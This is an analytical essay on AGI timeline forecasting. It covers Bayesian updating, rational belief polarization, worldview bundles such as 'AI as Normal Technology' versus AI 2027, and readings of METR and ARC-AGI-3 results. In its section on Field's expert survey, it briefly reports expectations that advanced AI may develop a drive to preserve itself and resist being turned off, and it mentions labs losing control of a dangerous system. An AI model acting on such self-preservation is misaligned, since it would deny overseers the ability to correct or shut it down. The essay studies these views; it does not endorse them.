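Some of the predictions that were too slow came from people who weren't sceptics. Half of the people in the 2025 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and they still underestimated revenue by almost half. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts made that January. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50% time horizon already looked too low. The forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year also seemed wrong, though the case turned out to be ambiguous. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change, from expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting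 faster progress.

When both sides are wrong in the same direction, the size of the likelihood ratio depends on how sure they were. Suppose one person predicted 60% on Cybench and another 50%, and each treated their error as normally distributed. The actual score of 82% favors the first by only 2 to 1 if both had a standard deviation of 20 points, but by 15 to 1 if both had a standard deviation of 10. The recent results therefore count more heavily against confident sceptics than against cautious ones with the same median.

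Some failed predictions hardly bear on timelines. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades predictions that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. He misjudged how quickly competitors would catch up, but the scorecard leaves his prediction of AGI by 2027 open.

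Revenue is more informative, because slow adoption is one of the late obstacles. Patel says that models become more impressive at the rate short-timeline people predict, but more useful at the rate long-timeline people predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports him, except that the three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Later, on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the AI Futures Project reported that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. Sceptics who expected businesses to find little use for AI should have changed their minds by now, but those who expect adoption to slow when AI has to replace whole jobs have less reason to.

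### Surprising results and unreliable measurements

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the best candidate for a recent result that did help separate short from long timelines. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

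A result that is unlikely on both views can still favor one of them, but possible measurement error weakens that evidence. Suppose a speedup of this size had a 4% chance if AGI is near and a 0.5% chance if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 8, enough to raise a forecaster's probability that AGI is near from 20% to 67%. But nobody observed the speedup directly, and if METR's method also had a 5% chance of producing such a high estimate by mistake, the chance of getting that estimate is about 8.8% if AGI is near and 5.5% if it is far. The ratio falls to 1.6, and the forecaster moves only from 20% to 29%.

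It is hard for outsiders to judge how likely a mistake was. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing that evidence might bring the two sides closer together than another surprising estimate would.

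### What could separate them, and when

Good tests of such disagreements are hard to find. In the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, the best question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. There may be better tests for timelines, because the two sides disagree sharply about what automated research would achieve.

By the end of 2027 we should know more about whether the speedup at Anthropic compounds. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If the pace doubled again while computing power and data grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence against Erdil, who doubts that automated researchers could do this. If AI did far more of the research and the pace stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against a rapid intelligence explosion.

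Data from real work could also help distinguish short from long timelines within a year. Naam estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If OpenAI's figure doubled every four months, it would pass two hours by late 2027. Naam expects much slower growth, so reaching two hours would count heavily against his view. Reaching only 30 minutes would count against the expectation that companies will soon replace their researchers, provided the tasks hadn't become harder.

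A more decisive test is whether an AI company can do its research without human researchers by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz would find it surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to this existed by then and nobody had slowed down. Suppose the chance of success is 60% if AGI is near and 5% if it is far. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 12 and would raise our original forecasters' probabilities that AGI is near from 20% and 80% to 75% and 98%. Failure would instead lower them to 10% and 63%, a gap of 53 points. A deliberate pause would make failure even less informative, because both sides would then expect it.

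Learning on the job is easier to test early. A company could give an agent an unfamiliar job for three months and compare its improvement with that of a new employee. If agents kept up with people in several occupations, forecasters whose long timelines depend on AI struggling to learn on the job would have to shorten them considerably. Physical work and the replacement of whole jobs will probably take until the 2030s to test, since even a capable system would need robots, factories and willing employers.

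## How the same evidence can rationally push people apart

Weak evidence leaves a disagreement about as wide as it was, but shared evidence can also push two people further apart. This polarization can happen even when both people follow Bayes' rule exactly, although psychologists usually treat it as a sign of bias.

### The capital punishment experiment

In the best-known demonstration, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates two invented studies, one appearing to show that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Some of the students favored capital punishment and others opposed it. The students read a summary of each study, then further details and criticisms, and reported how their beliefs had changed.

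After reading the two studies, supporters of the death penalty became surer that it deters crime, and opponents became surer that it doesn't. Someone who gave the studies equal weight would have finished roughly where they began. As Lord and colleagues had predicted, each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing. The researchers concluded that people take welcome evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest, so even random findings can strengthen what they already believe.

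Lord and colleagues didn't object to the students trusting one study more than the other. We are right to suspect a report of a herbal cure for cancer because it contradicts so much of what we know. The researchers thought the students' mistake was to discount one study because of a belief and then count the other as new support for that belief.

The effect may be less common than its fame suggests. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization in people's own reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. It was generally stronger among people with extreme views. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* calls genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. Some people who seem to polarize started out neutral and have only formed a moderate opinion.

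### A jump in a benchmark score

Suppose Nora and Tom both give a 50% chance that AGI is near, and the best score on a well-known benchmark then jumps. They agree on how likely such a jump was in each of four cases:

| | If AGI is near | If AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks track ability | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Companies mostly tune models for the test | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, a higher score is evidence that AGI is far away. This can make sense because a company whose models have stopped improving in general needs another way to show progress, and training for a famous test is an easy one. A company close to AGI has less need to do this and better uses for its staff. The row is also consistent with probability theory. Its two figures are chances of the same event under different assumptions, so they don't have to add up to 1, and either can be larger.

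Nora is 90% confident that benchmarks track ability. She therefore puts the chance of a jump in benchmark scores at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 if AGI is near and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 2.3, so seeing a jump raises her probability that AGI is near from 50% to 70%. Tom is only 10% confident that benchmarks track ability, so his figures are 0.44 and 0.57. His ratio is 0.77, and the same jump lowers his probability from 50% to 44%. On these assumptions, a jump should raise the probability for anyone more than about 29% confident in benchmarks and lower it for anyone less confident.

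The jump raises Nora's confidence that benchmarks track ability only from 90% to 91%, and Tom's only from 10% to 11%. To settle that question they need other evidence, such as whether the model does equally well on similar questions written after its training ended, or whether people who use it for real work notice an improvement. Both would move to 73% if they learned for certain that benchmarks track ability, and to 40% if they learned that companies mostly tune for the test.

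Even an imperfect check would narrow the gap. Suppose a high score has a 90% chance of holding up on new questions if benchmarks track ability, and a 20% chance if they don't. Nora and Tom would move to 72% and 52% if the score holds up, and to 58% and 40% if it doesn't. Their 26-point gap would shrink to 20 points in the first case and 18 in the second.

### Which beliefs allow polarization

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when such cases can arise. They represent beliefs as Bayesian networks, diagrams with arrows from each factor to whatever it directly affects. They assume that two people agree on the arrows and their associated probabilities, and can differ only about the factors that nothing else in the network affects.

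If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, these two people can't move in opposite directions. They agree on how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so they have the same likelihood ratio. They can polarize only if some background factor affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis, as tuning for the test does. CAS LMU's *Polarization and disagreement* notes that a small difference in how far people trust their sources can be enough.

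The same networks also allow people's beliefs to move towards each other. Many psychologists had accepted that this convergence could be rational but denied that polarization could. Jern and colleagues show that any network of this type that allows convergence also allows polarization, and vice versa. When they filled such networks with random probabilities, beliefs moved apart in about 5 to 12% of trials.

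They also built a model that could explain the 1979 result. In it, a supporter of the death penalty is 80% sure that it deters crime, but thinks there is a 20% chance that most experts agree. An opponent has the reverse beliefs. If the experts are right, a study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct result. If they are wrong, their bias makes each study no better than a coin toss.

Two studies are more likely to conflict if study results are random, so the conflict suggests that the experts are wrong. The supporter, who thinks the experts probably deny deterrence, becomes more confident in it, going from 80% to 88%. The opponent, who thinks the experts probably accept deterrence, becomes less confident in it, going from 20% to 12%.

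The model answers the complaint that the students used a belief to support itself, because the prior enters the calculation only once and the order of the studies doesn't matter. The supporter ends at 88% whether she reads the unfavorable study first, falling to 67% before rising, or the favorable one first, rising to 93% before falling.

The real students mostly followed this pattern, with both groups moving toward whichever study they had just read. But supporters who started with the favorable study became slightly more confident after reading the unfavorable one, which the model doesn't predict. Lord and colleagues didn't report how much individual answers varied, so it is hard to know whether this exception was due to chance.

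### When more data should bring people together

Nora and Tom won't necessarily keep disagreeing. Suppose that test after test shows a jump, and that each jump is independent of the others once we know which of the four cases is true.

| Jumps in a row | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 44% |
| 4 | 95% | 35% |
| 8 | 99% | 53% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

Tom becomes more sceptical at first. But if AGI were far away and companies were only tuning for the test, 40% of the tests should show no jump. So after eight jumps in a row, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that benchmarks track ability.

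David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, two people who watch the same stream of data indefinitely will eventually make almost identical forecasts of all the data still to come. The main condition is that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible.

The theorem does not limit how long opinions can take to merge. If the data include AGI's arrival, forecasts of its date must eventually merge, but this may not happen until AGI exists. The theorem also concerns predictions of future data, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about how to interpret the data.

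Nora and Tom eventually agreed because they knew exactly how often jumps would occur in each case. Suppose instead that they are unsure of those rates, and that 60% of hundreds of tests have shown a jump. Both now expect a jump in 60% of future tests. But if Nora thinks that rate is three times as likely when AGI is near, and Tom thinks it is three times as likely when AGI is far, they will still disagree about timelines. If both started at 50%, Nora will end up 75% confident that AGI is near, and Tom 25%. Further tests with the same rate won't bring them closer.

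Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a very small doubt about what the data mean can cause a large disagreement. In a version of their simplest example, one person initially gives a claim a probability of one third, and the other gives it two thirds. If the claim is true, the first expects almost exactly 70% of signals to be favorable, and the second expects almost exactly 71%. Each also leaves a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing.

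If 70% of the signals are favorable, the first person becomes nearly certain that the claim is true. The second had considered that figure very unlikely, so he decides that the signals mean nothing and returns to his prior. Whatever the percentage, their final probabilities differ by at least a third. Before seeing the signals, each is almost certain that he will learn the truth and the other won't.

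Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with a university president deciding whether to promote someone with papers in a journal that supposedly accepts only exceptional work. Five papers would impress her more than three, but 2,000 would make her doubt the journal.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of doubt. In one standard case, agreement survives if people consider large surprises extremely unlikely, as a normal distribution implies, but not if they assign them more probability. AGI forecasters also don't have a nearly endless stream of data. Still, the result weakens the argument that long shared experience will give people the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires.

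### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome evidence

So far, both people have examined all the evidence equally. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that people in experiments like the 1979 one examine unwelcome studies more closely than welcome ones. The flaws they find are often real, and a real flaw counts just as much when the person who found it was hoping to find one.

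People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor. Someone who believes the death penalty deters murder will probably accept that as the explanation. Someone who doesn't may look for another and find a plausible one, such as a difference in income. For that person, the murder rates are then weaker evidence of deterrence, because income could also explain them.

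Kelly concludes that the two people no longer have the same evidence in the broad sense, which includes the explanations each has thought of. Both may therefore be responding reasonably to the evidence they have. He adds that scientists also spend more time on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on those that fit it, and few people call that irrational.

In the same way, a long-timeline forecaster may look for reasons why METR's time horizon overstates progress, while a short-timeline forecaster looks for reasons why METR's 2025 trial understated how much AI helps programmers, and both will find some. But people can tell each other about flaws and alternative explanations, so Kelly's argument explains more of the disagreement among people who have read mainly one side than of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

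Kelly also concedes that anyone who knows about this habit should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it. Suppose there are ten studies, five suggesting that AGI is near and five that it is far. A sound study gets the right answer two thirds of the time, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of its result. But 40% of studies are so flawed that their results are random.

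A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that AGI is near checks only the five studies that count against her view and rejects two of them. If she accepts all five studies that support her view, she has five studies for it and three against, a combined likelihood ratio of 4, and moves to 86%. Someone who starts at 40% and does the reverse moves to 14%.

However, she hasn't checked the welcome studies, and each has a 40% chance of being worthless, which reduces its likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.5. The five welcome studies then have a combined ratio of 7.6, against 8 for the three sound studies on the other side, so she ends at 59%. With the same correction, the other forecaster ends at 41%. They moved apart only because they didn't account for having checked just the unwelcome studies.

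### Polarization that people can see coming

In standard Bayesian models, a person's current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is, so they can't expect the next piece of evidence to raise or lower their forecast on average. If the benchmark score had stayed flat, Tom's forecast would have risen to 57% and Nora's would have fallen to 26%. Before the result, they could predict that they would disagree, but not whose forecast would be higher.

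The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that we can often use the views of people around us to predict how our own opinions will develop. He thinks this predictability is a serious problem for most rational explanations of polarization. In 1961, for example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain philosophical distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could have predicted his future view from his choice. Yet choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about the distinction.

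*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) offers an explanation based on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that people can't be sure how to interpret. Suppose someone sees strings of letters with gaps, and half of the strings can be completed to make a word. If she finds a word, she knows the string can be completed, but if she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she missed it.

Suppose she finds a word in a quarter of the strings. A standard Bayesian who knew her own success rate would lower her confidence in each remaining string from 50% to 33%, and her average across all the strings would stay at 50%. But someone unsure how good she is at the puzzle might reasonably lower it only to 47%. Her average would then rise to about 60%, and she could have predicted that rise.

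Dorst thinks checking arguments works in a similar way. A flaw is clear once we find it, but if we find none, the argument may be sound or we may have missed something. People who are better at spotting flaws in opposing arguments than in arguments for their own side will therefore drift towards their own side, even if they can expect each check to make their beliefs more accurate.

This requires giving up the standard assumption that rational people are never unsure whether they are being rational, but many real people do have such doubts. A critic can reply that the puzzle solver could check the answers, learn her success rate and correct for it. When AGI forecasters look for a flaw and don't find one, however, they rarely learn whether there was one, so their evidence may stay ambiguous for much longer. Kelly's advice still seems to apply if they know which way they tend to drift.

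### Signs of bias

Showing that polarization could be rational doesn't show that a particular person is reasoning rationally. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students in the 1979 study reasoned as their model describes, only that the data don't rule this out. They tested their account on 417 people, who judged which of two classes of disease a patient had after seeing conflicting test results. When the account predicted that people would become more certain, more of them did so than in a control group. But at most 43% became more certain, and in one version of the task the most common response was to become less certain.

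Almost any stubborn forecaster could also invent a suitable background belief afterwards and claim to have held it all along. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) takes a more demanding approach to beliefs about climate change by fitting Bayesian networks to experimental data.

Asking AGI forecasters in advance how they would respond to each possible result can help reveal bias. Tom's drop to 44% after a jump in the benchmark score is rational only if a flat score would have raised his forecast. If he would have lowered it after a flat score too, no set of probabilities can justify both responses. Nora is also inconsistent if she raises her forecast after a jump but decides after a flat score that benchmarks never mattered.

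Researchers could also vary the order in which people read the evidence. An ideal Bayesian would reach the same final view whatever the order. If the study people read first has more influence on their final views, something other than ideal Bayesian updating is involved, though it might be the honest search for alternative explanations that Kelly describes. Researchers could also ask people to judge a study's methods before seeing its findings. A surprising result can be a good reason to suspect an error, but a sample of 16 people is equally small whatever the study found.

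People who polarize rationally should be able to name the background question that divides them, and their views should move closer when someone answers it. If the model did well on new questions and Tom kept finding new reasons to ignore its scores, his original doubt about tuning probably wasn't what kept his forecast low.

Few forecasters record enough to allow such checks, but participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk did estimate how particular events would change their minds. Once one of those events has happened or its deadline has passed, someone could ask them again and see whether their views changed as they had estimated.

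## Worldviews that tie many beliefs together

Nora and Tom disagreed about one background question, whether benchmarks track ability. Real forecasters disagree about many such questions, and their answers tend to correlate. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 will often also expect it to transform the economy quickly, worry about losing control of it, and want governments to act now. A worldview is a set of background assumptions that shape a person's answers to all these questions.

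### Why beliefs go together

Some of these beliefs are logically connected. Nobody can consistently think extinction from powerful AI by 2050 is more likely than powerful AI existing by then. Others have a common cause. For example, someone who thinks an intelligent enough system could get around most practical obstacles has a reason to expect both rapid change and serious danger, although neither implies the other.

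Beliefs can also be correlated even when neither supports the other. Suppose many researchers at one university expect AGI soon and are vegetarians, because they picked up both from the same friends. Even if the correlation is strong, a researcher who learns that AGI is far away has no reason to start eating meat.

We can tell these cases apart by asking people how they would change one belief if they learned that another was false. A survey that asks each question once can't show this. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their forecasts of extinction when they assumed AGI by 2070, so for them the connection between timelines and risk was more than social.

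### What one lost argument does to a worldview

Suppose someone is 90% confident in the worldview (W) that practical obstacles will keep AI's effects gradual. If W is true, she thinks there is an 80% chance that law firms will hire as many junior lawyers in 2030 as they do now, and an 80% chance that AI companies will still need human researchers then. If W is false, she gives each claim a 40% chance. Her overall probability for each claim is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 76%.

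The claim about lawyers then turns out to be false. The chance of this was 20% if W is true and 60% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is one third. Her odds on W fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or from 90% to 75%, and her probability for the claim about researchers falls only from 76% to 70%. Her opponent was entirely right about lawyers, but Bayes' rule requires only this small change on researchers, so she isn't being stubborn. If W didn't connect the two claims, her probability for the second wouldn't have changed at all.

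If more such claims fail, and the failures are independent once we know whether W is true, her confidence in W falls slowly at first and then quickly:

| Failed claims | Confidence in W | Probability of the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 76% |
| 1 | 75% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

Failures are rarely independent, so a real worldview would usually take longer to collapse.

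### Duhem's point

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments and other theories. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of these is false, but not which one.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that automated research would make AI progress much faster, and 60% confident that companies will have enough computing power for it. She treats the two claims as independent, and together they imply that progress will double in speed by 2028. It doesn't, so at least one of the claims is false. If this outcome was equally likely under each of the other three combinations of true and false, her confidence in automated research falls only to 78%, while her confidence in the supply of computing power falls to 13%.

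A second forecaster starts with the two figures reversed. After the same failure, he is 13% confident that automated research would make progress much faster and 78% confident that companies have the computing power. Both forecasters followed Bayes' rule, and each lost more confidence in the assumption they had trusted less.

This gives people some freedom to protect a worldview, but they have to accept what their explanations imply. If the first forecaster now thinks computing power is scarce, she should also expect the shortage to delay other AI projects. She is making excuses if she blames a shortage whenever a prediction fails but ignores it when she makes the next one.

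### "AI as Normal Technology" and *AI 2027*

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay that describes a very different future. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they compare it to electricity, which they also count as "normal" despite its importance.

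In a newsletter guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe worldviews as combinations of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, predictions and perhaps values that reinforce one another in a "tight bundle". They doubt that anyone can consistently combine parts of the normal-technology view with parts of *AI 2027*. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, as the table above would lead us to expect.

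The two teams have different ideas of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human abilities more to people's mastery of tools than to biology. They see AI as another tool, so better AI also raises the level of human ability that AI would have to surpass. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

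Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to think evolution made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he was assuming the biological view of human ability that they had rejected. But the dispute passes Chalmers's test for a real disagreement, because we can drop the word "superintelligence" and still ask whether an AI system would beat a team of trained people using simple software.

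They also disagree about what will limit progress. In *AI 2027* the main obstacle is the difficulty of AI research, which AI systems overcome by doing the research themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That is why their essay hardly discusses self-improving AI, which surprised Alexander. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

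Diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, is one of those outside limits. Companies have to turn a new capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws may have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor show how slow the last step can be with the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects AI's effects to take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits.

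The two sides disagree about how fast AI has spread so far. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. But they reported that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically. They regard this as an example of the slow work of building good products. Someone with short timelines could reply that one software update removed the barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that both sides seemed to grow more certain as more evidence came out.

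### What each side counts as evidence

Some readers who were disappointed by GPT-5 became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, who told them this was a mistake. Their thesis is that AI's effects will be gradual *even if* its capabilities advance rapidly, so they don't think a model's performance should count for or against it. They therefore give most news about new models a likelihood ratio close to 1.

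That makes it important to know what would change their minds, and they say self-improving AI would. According to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a good test because it has a date and concerns a product people use, though people could still disagree about what counts as "fairly general".

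Scoring their view over a longer period is harder. The *AI 2027* team has asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and they decline because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. They call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction, so if AI did transform the world quickly, they could say people had failed to follow their advice. They accept, however, that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed.

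### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. It grew partly out of a workshop that July, where people from both teams spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

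The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both teams think that AI will be a normal technology until about that point, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They agree that AI could reach top scores on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. They also support several policies, including protecting whistleblowers, auditing AI companies and keeping AI out of control of critical systems.

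They disagree about how much the benchmark scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The other three gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They think some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

Both teams also expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That may already be in doubt, because Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude may not have done this independently, since Alpoge was involved, and not everyone would call mathematics science. But if the expectation turns out to be wrong, each team can blame a different assumption, as Duhem would predict. Kokotajlo could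 conclude that AI is improving faster than he thought, while Narayanan could conclude that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof without feedback from the real world.

### Evidence that beliefs come in bundles

The two teams are small and chose to write down systematic views, so they may be unusually consistent. Severin Field looked for bundles of beliefs in a broader group by surveying 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Most of the people he invited had published machine learning papers, and about 10% of invitees responded.

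Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI won't have goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and tend to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

The second group knew more about AI safety. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowledge may not have caused their concern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety. The abstract's figure of 21% for experts who had heard of instrumental convergence counts only those who knew it at least fairly well. Another 63% had at most heard of it.

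The clusters were also fairly loose. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Of all the experts, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, including many who considered them overstated.

Some of the clustering may be purely social. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through one fellowship, and they differed from the other experts on nearly every question. Combining two groups like this produces correlations between beliefs even if nobody in either group sees those beliefs as connected. The survey also asked when people *should* build AGI rather than when they will, so it can't show whether AGI timelines belong to either cluster.

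Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of survey answers. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and premises, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. In the debate about existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes and effects, and 26% were about the future. Only 19% were about current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises.

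A single assumption can support several others. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate catastrophic risks from AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. One comparison of their views found seven disagreements, four of which would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

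Koçak and colleagues summarize the debate about existential risk as design versus emergence, where optimists see AI as something its makers design and pessimists think its abilities emerge in ways its makers can't foresee. They summarize the debate about jobs as continuity versus rupture, with optimists expecting new jobs to replace old ones as they did in the past. The contrast between continuity and rupture is close to the difference between Narayanan and Kokotajlo. But the study analyzed each debate separately, so it doesn't show whether a podcast guest who expects continuity in jobs also sees AI as something people design. Language models made most of the study's judgments, and what guests say on a podcast may not be what convinced them.

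In their historical study, Fisher and Severini divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They trace the division to three questions: whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress accelerates. A person's answers to these could affect many of their predictions about AI. But transformationalists disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it will be good or bad.

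### People who break the bundle

Ray Kurzweil is one transformationalist who accepts only some of the beliefs in the bundle. Like Kokotajlo, he expects progress to accelerate, but this gives him hope. He predicts that humans will merge with machines and calls this our destiny. An early date implies danger only if we also assume that powerful AI will be hard to control, and a person can reject that assumption without changing the date.

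Other people accept rapid technical progress but not its economic consequences. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026) takes seriously the idea that superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, but rejects the economics of *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, as absurd. *AI 2040* describes economic growth of 50% in 2032 and employment falling to 12%. In the same issue, the writer Sebastian Mallaby says AI is advancing extremely fast but companies will take a while to reorganize around it. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration held a similar combination of views.

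Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone can consistently accept one set without the other. Their views are therefore less tightly linked than their warning about mixing worldviews suggests. A reader could agree that businesses will adopt AI slowly and still think that a laboratory might lose control of a dangerous system before most businesses had adopted it.

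Someone can also take a middle position without mixing the two worldviews, by giving each a 50% chance, working out what each implies for a given question, and averaging the answers. If one worldview gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance and the other gives it 5%, the average is 37.5%. Neither side would defend that figure, but it is consistent. Evidence that favors one worldview by 3 to 1 would raise this person's confidence in it from 50% to 75%, but would raise the confidence of someone who started at 95% by only about three points.

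## How the two sides read the results of 2024 to 2026

Forecasters who expect AGI soon and those who expect it later rarely dispute the published results of AI tests. They disagree about what else must be true before a result counts as evidence about AGI, and their answers often come from their existing worldviews. They have disagreed about five results from the past two years: scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, METR's time horizon, advances in mathematics, the automation of AI research, and the sales of AI companies.

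### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy but that nobody can solve from memorized knowledge alone. OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version in December 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since released harder ones. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and goal by trying things. People can solve every game.

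In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

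Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI had argued in July for counting such software, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. They noticed that the standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Turning on two memory features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. In their view, the low score had measured the harness as well as the model.

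TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view, that an assembled system, not the model OpenAI sells, achieved the 99.9%. It quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, who wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

None of these people was forecasting a date, but a forecaster has to decide whether the software counts. An employer would pay for whatever system does the job, regardless of which part remembers the instructions, so the software should count as long as it is general. OpenAI's memory features seem general, since any developer can use them and they contain no hints about particular games. A person who wrote a separate harness for each game would have done some of the thinking.

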